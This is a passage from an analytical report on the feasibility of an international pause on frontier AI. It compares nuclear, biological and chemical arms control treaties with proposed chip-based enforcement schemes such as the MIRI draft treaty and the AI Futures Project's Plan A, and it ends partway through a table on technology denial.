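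Four states acquired nuclear weapons outside the rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons before the NPT existed, and India and Pakistan openly tested theirs in 1998. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed that decision, and left in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty survived these four failures because a ninth nuclear state makes the world more dangerous without removing other states' reason to abstain. An AI pause could not survive four such failures if one superintelligence were enough to cause a disaster.

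India objects that the NPT sorts states by the date of their first nuclear test. The five recognized nuclear states may keep their weapons while the rest must accept inspections, and the promise to disarm has no deadline. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". The complaint has more force now that no treaty limits American or Russian arsenals and China's is growing. The latest review of the NPT opened in April 2026, during a war with Iran that Trump said was needed to keep Iran from getting the bomb.

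A pause that let the United States and China keep their existing models and chips while forbidding other countries to catch up would invite the same complaint. MIRI's draft is less open to that complaint because it would stop the superpowers too. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives this difference as its main reason for considering non-proliferation an imperfect model. The NPT stops an existing weapon from spreading, whereas MIRI wants to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. That is fairer to other countries, but it would require far more of the United States and China than the NPT required of the five nuclear-weapon states.

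### Few cases, chosen by the parties

The seven treaties in the table are a small sample, and they are not independent. The United States helped negotiate all of them, and every two-party treaty was between Washington and Moscow. If those two governments had unusual reasons to cooperate, such as the memory of the Cuban missile crisis, their record may be weak evidence of how Washington and Beijing would act.

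The number of parties also varied with the subject of the treaty. Washington and Moscow negotiated alone over weapons that only they had in quantity, and brought in other states to stop those weapons from spreading. The table has no case in which the same limit applied to two states in one decade and twenty in another, so the effect of the number of parties can't be separated from the effect of what they were giving up.

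Governments also chose which weapons to discuss. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, draws on the strategist Colin Gray to argue that hostile states will not limit the capabilities they consider critical to their goals. If so, successful treaties mostly cover weapons the parties did not consider critical, and a pause on AI, which both leaders consider vital, would be much harder to agree. The INF Treaty counts somewhat against this, because it abolished two whole classes of missile that both sides had deployed. States may also sign a treaty without sharing a wish for restraint. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of negotiators, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the ABM Treaty.

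Willingness to make a deal may also have little to do with the number of parties. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to ask how to verify it. According to the New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Such an opening could come regardless of how many states are frontier-capable.

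MIRI prefers a comparison with wartime alliances. Britain and the Soviet Union were hostile to each other, but from 1941 they fought on the same side, along with more than 40 other countries, because they feared Germany more than each other. In such cases a shared threat mattered more than the size of the group. But Germany had already attacked both Britain and the Soviet Union when they became allies, and MIRI concedes that a reader could object that the threat from superintelligence is neither clear nor external.

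## The Biological Weapons Convention and widely spread capability

Few states could build the weapons that nuclear treaties limit, but almost any state with vaccine plants and trained microbiologists could make some kind of biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 therefore shows what can happen to a ban on something many states can make. Governments negotiated it in about three years and nearly all have joined, but they have never agreed on a way to check that members comply.

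### What the convention prohibits

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The convention had 189 members in September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190. The Implementation Support Unit is the convention's entire permanent staff, and in 2022 the members agreed to enlarge it from three people to four.

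The convention's ban depends on purpose. A state may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, but not in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The negotiators needed this wording because the same germs and equipment are used in medicine, farming and brewing. An inspector who found a tank of anthrax would therefore still have to work out what it was for.

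The convention has no inspectors, partly because neither superpower wanted them. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections on its territory. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and its officials doubted that inspections would work. A British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints, but the final text sends them to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members had vetoes. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, no state used this procedure until October 2022, when Russia complained about laboratories in Ukraine. The council did not adopt Russia's draft resolution.

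Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports on matters such as their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and added vaccine plants in 1991. The most reports submitted in one year is 113, so about two in five members sent none even then.

### Why inspectors can't count biological weapons

Bacteria that divide every half-hour multiply a thousandfold in five hours, so a state with enough fermentation tanks could destroy all but one vial of its stock and grow a new arsenal within weeks. Inspectors who found no weapons would learn little about what the state could have a month later. With plutonium, by contrast, inspectors can weigh the material and compare the amount with what the state's reactors should have produced.

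The amounts needed are also small. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, spread over Washington on a calm night, could kill between one and three million people, while a tonne of sarin, a nerve agent, would kill several thousand.

In 1999 and 2000 an American defence agency tested how easily a small group could hide a biological weapons plant. Its staff bought commercial equipment for about $1.6 million, and no single purchase would have alarmed a supplier. They built a working plant in the Nevada desert and used it to make a harmless relative of anthrax.

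### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and became one of its three depositary governments. The next year it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and vaccine agency that developed biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and said that more than 30,000 people had worked for it. He described a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that in wartime could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year. The Soviet army also ran its own laboratories.

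Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Firm evidence of a weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories.

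In the earlier example of a repeated race, a state needs a patience of 0.5 to keep an agreement if others discover a breach within a year. If discovery takes 16 years, as it did here, the state needs a patience of 0.96. Finke argues that if signatories to an AI agreement had no way to shut down one another's chips, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The Soviet case shows that concern for reputation can do little to secure compliance when a state expects to keep its cheating secret.

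However, the worst known violation had little to do with how many states could make biological weapons. The violator was the Soviet Union, one of the two strongest powers, and Alibek wrote that his superiors believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union alone would have had the same problem.

### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol to add verification. The 2001 draft ran to about 200 pages and would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and could have investigated a suspicious site or outbreak at a member's request.

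On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He gave three main reasons:

- The protocol would not make it easier to tell whether a state was complying, because legitimate and forbidden work look alike.
- It would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons, which could simply work at a site it had not declared.
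- Visits could expose secrets of American biodefence and of drug companies.

The negotiations stopped, and in December the United States tried to end the group's mandate. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still says it regrets that the talks failed.

Mahley's third reason is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival reveal too much. But his case was not conclusive. Many European governments agreed that visits would miss some cheating but still wanted them, because a large programme would be harder to hide if a state had to declare its sites and explain them to visitors. The protocol might have exposed a programme as large as Biopreparat while missing a plant like the one in Nevada.

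### The working group in 2026

Members took up verification again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, as CBW Events noted in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). At the annual meeting the following week, delegates could not agree on their programme of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

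They did better in August 2026. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of their report's text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), by Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings for two decades. The group is further from inspections than that percentage suggests, because the nearly finished text on verification mostly lists what a later group might discuss, and American delegates had questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Agreement on each paragraph is also provisional until the members adopt the whole report. They had five working days left to do so, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

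The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, over exports, between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes and states that want to keep the right to refuse to export them. A pause that restricted chip sales would probably provoke the same dispute, with more money at stake.

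The consensus rule gives each of 189 governments a veto, but the states that have used or threatened to use it are mostly ones that no small group could leave out. The United States ended the 2001 talks. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the objections in recent sessions came from Russia and Iran, while the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft. The veto rule is therefore weaker support for keeping a group small than it first appears.

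### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Dozens of countries have a chemical industry that could make chemical weapons. Like the BWC, the convention defines weapons by their purpose, but it adds things that inspectors can check.

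The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk. Firms that handle more than set amounts must declare their plants. For a Schedule 3 chemical, plants must be declared above 30 tonnes a year and can be inspected above 200 tonnes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has around 500 staff, carries out the inspections.

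| | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Amount that could kill many thousands | Kilograms | Tonnes |
| Routine inspections | None | Declared plants and stockpiles |
| Destruction of stockpiles | Each state on its own word | About 72,000 tonnes under inspection |

In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies accepted inspections partly because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did with ozone-depleting chemicals, and American firms did not want to lose customers if the United States stayed out.

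Syria shows the limits of this system. It joined in October 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries then helped to destroy. The OPCW found the declaration incomplete. Its investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and inspectors have visited many times since February 2025. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026, and TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that 67 members sponsored the decision. In August 2026, 42 munitions left over from Assad's programme were destroyed, according to the UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

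Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules, because water companies and factories everywhere use it. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, but inspectors cannot look for a stockpile of something every country has. The convention was therefore weakest where the capability was widespread, as it is for biological weapons.

Russia is a harder case, because it destroyed its declared stockpile under inspection but secretly kept a small stock of other agents, which even a large inspectorate did not prevent. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses it of using the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018 and of deploying riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. Russia denies using Novichok.

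### Number of states or what can be counted?

The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions have almost the same members and ban weapons that dozens of states could make, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. The number of capable states can't explain that difference. A better explanation is that inspectors have more to count with chemical weapons, which are made by the tonne, in large plants, from materials that firms buy and sell.

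Timing also helps explain why the chemical convention has an inspectorate and the biological convention does not. Negotiators finished the chemical convention in 1992, when Moscow and Washington were unusually cooperative and both wanted to get rid of large, ageing stockpiles. The biological protocol reached its final stage under a new American administration that was sceptical of arms control. With different timing, the biological convention might have gained a modest inspectorate, though not one that could count weapons.

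The chemical case also shows that verification is possible even when a technology is dual-use. Inspectors routinely enter private factories that make pesticides and plastics, under rules that protect trade secrets. AI chips are also dual-use, but they are made in few places and are useful for frontier training only in large numbers, which makes them closer to the chemical case than the biological one.

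### Why so few states have built biological weapons

Guthrie argues that the BWC deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons less widespread than many people feared. Hardly any government now claims a right to have them. States that build them do so in secret and deny it, which keeps programmes smaller and makes it hard to train ordinary troops to use the weapons. On this reading, near-universal membership and a strong norm can hold even after capability has spread.

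The other reading is that governments gave up little. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. When Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

Neither reading fits every fact. Large American military sea trials in the 1960s suggested that biological weapons could work, and the Soviet Union is unlikely to have employed tens of thousands of people on something it considered useless. But the norm against chemical weapons is at least as old and as widely accepted, and Assad broke it when he found them useful against opponents who could not retaliate. This suggests that such norms hold best where the temptation to break them is weak. SIPRI warns that AI and synthetic biology are making the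 life sciences faster and more accessible, so a clearer test may be coming. If biological weapons became more precise and states still abstained, the evidence that the norm restrains them would be much stronger.

The Biological Weapons Convention offers limited support for the feasibility of a pause, whether states held back because the weapons were useless or because of a norm against them. Advanced AI has great commercial and military use, so the first kind of restraint would not carry over. The norm has held only in the sense that few states have broken it. If 189 states could each build a dangerous AI and each had an independent 1% chance of trying, there would be an 85% chance that at least one would try.

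### What would make AI more like biology

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, takes up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and runs on a single server with eight high-end chips. Like a vial of bacteria, a model is easy to hide, and inspectors could not find every copy.

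The strongest open-weight models in 2026 are mostly Chinese, so China's seven-month lag behind the United States roughly indicates how far open models trail the leading closed American models. The gap may be longer, since some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. If a pause began tomorrow, any state with a few servers could already have a model that was close to the frontier less than a year ago.

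Publishing AI models spreads the use of AI much more than the ability to advance it. A state that downloads a model can run it, but building a better one from scratch, which a pause limits, still takes thousands of chips. The distinction weakens when developers can improve a published model at low cost. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning its base model into R1 took 512 chips and about $294,000. This used roughly a twentieth of the computation that went into the base model. A state outside a pause could try the same with any base model published before the pause began, and falling compute needs would let it go further each year.

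Negotiators could ban the publication of models above a certain capability level, and the earlier they did so, the less capable the models already in circulation would be. To catch improvements to those models, inspectors would have to search ordinary data centres worldwide for clusters of a few hundred chips. Inspectors under the 2001 protocol would have faced a similar search among laboratories and vaccine plants.

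## Chip manufacturing as a means of enforcing a pause

Unlike dangerous bacteria, which nearly every country could grow, a frontier AI system needs thousands of specialised chips, and most of them come from a few factories in Taiwan. A coalition that controlled these factories and their suppliers could decide who gets new chips and use the makers' sales records to trace chips already sold.

Two proposals explain in detail how this might work: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In Plan A, the United States and China would at first let AI development continue under a shared capability limit that rose at the same pace for both. In the mid-2030s they would hold the limit at the level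 of the most gifted humans for about ten years. Both proposals depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia and a few other American companies design most AI chips. Their engineers use software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, or Siemens EDA, which is German-owned. They also need a kit of technical rules from the factory that will make the chip, because each factory's process is different. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that software companies and factories could work with inspectors to reject designs that a treaty forbids.

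The factory then builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For the finest layers, it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* cites a US government estimate that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands hold 90% of the overall market for chipmaking equipment. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and colleagues report that most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

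Manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor, which is so fast that it would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor on a shared base. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo then build the finished chips into servers for data centres.

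| Step | Main companies | Home governments | What a coalition could do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Block designs for forbidden chips |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | Stop new factories and withhold repairs from old ones |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Many | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Slow the building of new factories |
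| Making processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Count every processor, or halt output at once |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Limit the number of finished chips |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan | Count finished chips |

The table leaves out China's own chip industry. Outside it, every advanced chip passes through every step, so a coalition could stop production by fully controlling any one of them. Control of TSMC's factories would take effect immediately, but control of ASML would take effect slowly because machines that customers already own would keep running for some time.

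### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty.

These limits are based on the number of operations because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. Ideally, the parties to an agreement would judge each system on evidence that it was safe, but the science of AI safety is too immature for that.

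Under the draft, a cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity would have to be in a registered site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross that line by accident. At 10^15 operations a second each, they perform

16 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year.

The largest unregistered cluster would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which runs are banned, and about a week to reach the level at which a run needs approval.

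The separate limit on older models is much less secure. Sixteen chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 72 days. DeepSeek used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to turn its base model into R1, a job that 16 chips could do in three and a half months. To make a run of 10^23 FLOP take a year, the coalition would have to require registration of any cluster with more than three chips. The draft lets the treaty's technical body lower the registration threshold, and Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possibility, but they expect small clusters to be hard to find.

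### Registering new chips

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The same factories make phone processors, but inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication.

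Members could normally buy chips from one another, while sales to non-members would be refused by default. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council. Machines would face this stricter rule because they can produce chips for many years, while a chip lasts only a few. Without this rule, a country could join the treaty, build a chip industry and then leave.

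The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. In Gan's model, that would give each country more time to respond to a breakout, though each would still own the chips it had when the pause began.

Scher and colleagues considered going further by scrapping existing chips and shutting down the industry that makes them. A state that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. They chose to keep the chips because people could still use them to run existing models, and because they think inspectors can monitor that use. States therefore give up less by joining the treaty, but they can also break it more easily.

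Plan A uses a similar system. Chipmakers would sell only to licensed customers, and both American and Chinese auditors would check the factories. Critics called this a global surveillance state, but Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) compares it to the American rules for addictive medicines, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. He also notes that since January 2026 the US government has required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and submit chips to an outside laboratory, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

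### Finding the chips already in use

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute at the end of that year was less than a year old. If this growth continued after registration began, unregistered chips would soon be a small part of the total. Scher and colleagues argue, however, that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. The growth also supports acting early, because a coalition that started a year later could have about three times as much compute to trace.

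Large data centres are easy to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

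For smaller clusters, governments would order owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with sales records from chipmakers and server companies. They could also interview data-centre technicians, pose as buyers to catch illegal dealers, and pay for information. Public sources would not be enough, since in early 2025 Epoch AI's public dataset covered only 10–20% of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters, and its coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor.

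Members of the MIRI treaty would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the threshold into a registered site. Large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Broken chips would remain on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

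Much of this property is private. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects more broadly that Plan A imagines a president quickly reorganising the industry, even though private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and Congress and the courts could obstruct the president.

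### How many chips could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could together account for 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. The smuggling estimate given earlier implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China hid 1.5% of them, the hidden 30,000 could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours.

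Thirty-two chips could reach the same limit in a year. To prevent this, inspectors would have to account for all but about 30 of the 2 million chips, or more than 99.998%. No register is likely to be that complete, so enforcing the MIRI limit against a government determined to cheat would also depend on spies, defectors and whistleblowers.

Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips than a pause can because its declared AI systems keep improving. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over those systems. In a pause, the secret project would compete with systems that had stopped improving, so the same number of hidden chips would be more dangerous. But chips wear out, so a cheater with no secret supply of new chips would have fewer working ones each year.

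Smuggling makes even the total uncertain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The gap between the low and high estimates is many times the 30,000 chips that Plan A's figure would allow China to hide. Chinese police could probably trace many of the smuggled chips, but American inspectors would then have to rely on the government they suspected of hiding them.

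Ordinary devices are a smaller worry for now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. According to Alexander, the largest training run so far across scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips.

### Checking what registered chips do

A registered data centre could still train a forbidden model while claiming to do something else, so inspectors would also have to check how it used its chips. One option is to require slow connections between chips. Training requires chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, while running a finished model requires much less, so the data centre could still run models for customers but could not practically train a large one.

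Another method is for the operator to record the code and data for each block of computation, and for inspectors to rerun a random sample on chips they trust. Suppose an operator has falsified 5% of the blocks to hide a forbidden run. One check has a 5% chance of hitting a false block, and 60 checks have a 95% chance of hitting at least one (1 − 0.95^60), even if there are many thousands of blocks. This works only if the operator cannot change the records afterwards and the blocks account for everything the chips could have done. Inspectors could look for unrecorded work by measuring power and heat.

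Inspectors at the site could do much of this today, but checking remotely would require tamper-proof devices in or near the chips. Scher and colleagues think these would take two to five years to develop, and one to two years to fit to existing chips that inspectors were already tracking. Their interim plan is to keep inspectors in the data centres and have operators switch off any chips the inspectors cannot check. Alexander expects Plan A's monitoring technology to be ready in one to two years. The field is at an early stage. Cankaya describes a system that operators could add to existing data centres, and asks outside experts to find the mistakes in it (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*). The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that government and industry jointly build a fully verifiable data centre.

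Secrecy is a problem even if the technology works. The MIRI draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, but acknowledges that other members might consider this unfair. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects even more resistance to detailed checks on mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. He argues that governments could reduce verification costs and security concerns by investing in research now.

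### How better algorithms weaken the limit

Scher and colleagues estimate that the FLOP needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. If that continues, a run of 10^24 FLOP *t* years from now could match a run of 10^24 × 3^*t* FLOP today. If the FLOP needed fell sixfold each year instead, it could match a run of 10^24 × 6^*t* FLOP today.

| Years after the limit | Today's equivalent of 10^24 FLOP, at three times a year | At six times a year | Cluster size that would do the work of 16 chips today, at three times a year |
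|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 5.3 chips |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 chips |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0.2 chips |

After four years at the slower rate, a developer could legally train a model that today would take about four times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is usually estimated to have taken. The coalition could lower the limit each year to compensate, but it would soon have to register ordinary equipment. After four years at the slower rate, it would have to register equipment with a fifth of an H100's computing power, which is less than that of one top graphics card for video games. At the faster rate, the figure would be about one-eightieth of an H100, which a gaming laptop could provide. The share of the world's phones and computers needed to train one of today's frontier models would also fall over four years, from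 5–10% to about 0.1% at the slower rate.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. Inspectors could plan for steady improvement, but they might have no warning of another such jump.

### Limits on research

The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as chips. The research restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered computers, and improvements to AI chips and chipmaking. Developers could still work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

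A limit on algorithmic research would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Scher's later paper cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A cheater would still need more chips to test the ideas, because many that work in small experiments fail at scale, and the benefit of several important ones depends on the scale of training.

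People may be easier to monitor. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the frontier. He lists 28 ways to check on them and their employers, including resident auditors, AI tools that scan code for forbidden work, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US financial regulator already rewards whistleblowers and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Other methods on his list are less promising. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable.

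Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would reduce the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to about 1.12 (3^0.1). Thirty years under the ban would then bring the same gain as three years without it. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because a tenth of the researchers, concentrating on the best ideas, might make more than a tenth of the progress. AI systems may also come to do much of the research, and a secret project could copy them easily.

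Plan A instead requires developers to publish the research behind their models so that no company or country can gain a secret lead, but a hidden project could use that research too. Alexander accepts that no such deal could work once academic laboratories had enough computing power to train a dangerous model, and wants the deal to achieve its aims within a decade or two. A longer pause would therefore need limits on research. These need the cooperation of more governments than limits on chips do, because researchers can work anywhere with a few good computers, including in countries with no chip industry.

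### Which governments would have to consent

Even chip controls depend on cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which weakens the argument that a pause needs few parties.

How many governments must cooperate depends on what the coalition wants to do. Suppose that each of the four governments is 90% likely to cooperate and decides independently. All four would cooperate 66% of the time, but at least one would do so 99.99% of the time. One may be enough to halt production eventually, because advanced chips need every step of the supply chain. If Taiwan refused to close TSMC's AI production, the Netherlands could stop servicing the company's EUV machines. The coalition would have fewer alternatives for registering chips, because inspectors would have to enter the factories that make and package them. It would have fewer still for finding old chips, since each country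 controls access to its own data centres.

Alexander calls the chipmaking countries outside the United States and China "client states kept on very short leashes". Recent history partly supports him. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment after the United States imposed similar controls on China and pressed them to follow. But those restrictions mainly affected sales to China, and Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell elsewhere and develop better machines.

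A pause on the MIRI model would require much more. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix compete by offering better products each year, and the draft would restrict the research behind those improvements. The Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China, could also limit total production. The other four governments would have good reason to ask for compensation or seats on the council. The draft allows for new members with particular leverage over AI, but the council acts by consensus, so adding all four would raise the number of governments with a veto from two to six.

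Taiwan probably could not sign a pause agreement alongside China, so it would need a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chip factories are more sensitive than nuclear sites, however. Plan A would send Chinese auditors into them, and Taiwan's government, which fears a Chinese invasion, would probably insist on inspectors from elsewhere.

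Taiwan also has a security reason to keep its factories running. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips discourages China from attacking and gives other countries a reason to help if it does. Halting production would weaken that protection, while a register of chips would let the factories keep running. Taiwan, like the other three, would therefore probably want less in return for letting a coalition count its chips than for ending their production.

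## Does denying technology create independent industries?

A coalition that controlled chip production could deny chips and chipmaking machines to every state outside a pause. Those states might then build their own industry, as many critics of export controls expect. In a popular version of this argument, CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Turkey created its own drone industry because the United States refused to sell it drones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) claims more broadly that export controls have had limited long-run success in stopping the spread of technology.

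### What would count as evidence

An industry that appears after a denial may have developed anyway. CEPA also counts Israel among the competitors that American refusals created, but Israel was building drones in the 1970s. Similarly, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that the United States never restricted equipment for making solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Any estimate of a denial's effect should therefore start with what the excluded state would have built without it.

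The length of the delay caused by denial matters because a twenty-year delay could outlast a pause, even if the state eventually builds its own industry. The quality of the new product compared with the one it replaced also matters, because a state with chips ten years out of date might still be unable to reach the frontier.

| State and technology | Denial | Earlier work | Domestic result | Compared with the original |
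|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, atomic bomb | 1946 | Wartime research, reactor approved in 1945 | 1952 | Comparable, but the US tested a hydrogen bomb a month later |
| India, cryogenic rocket engine | 1993 | Small-scale research in the 1980s | 2014 | About as powerful |
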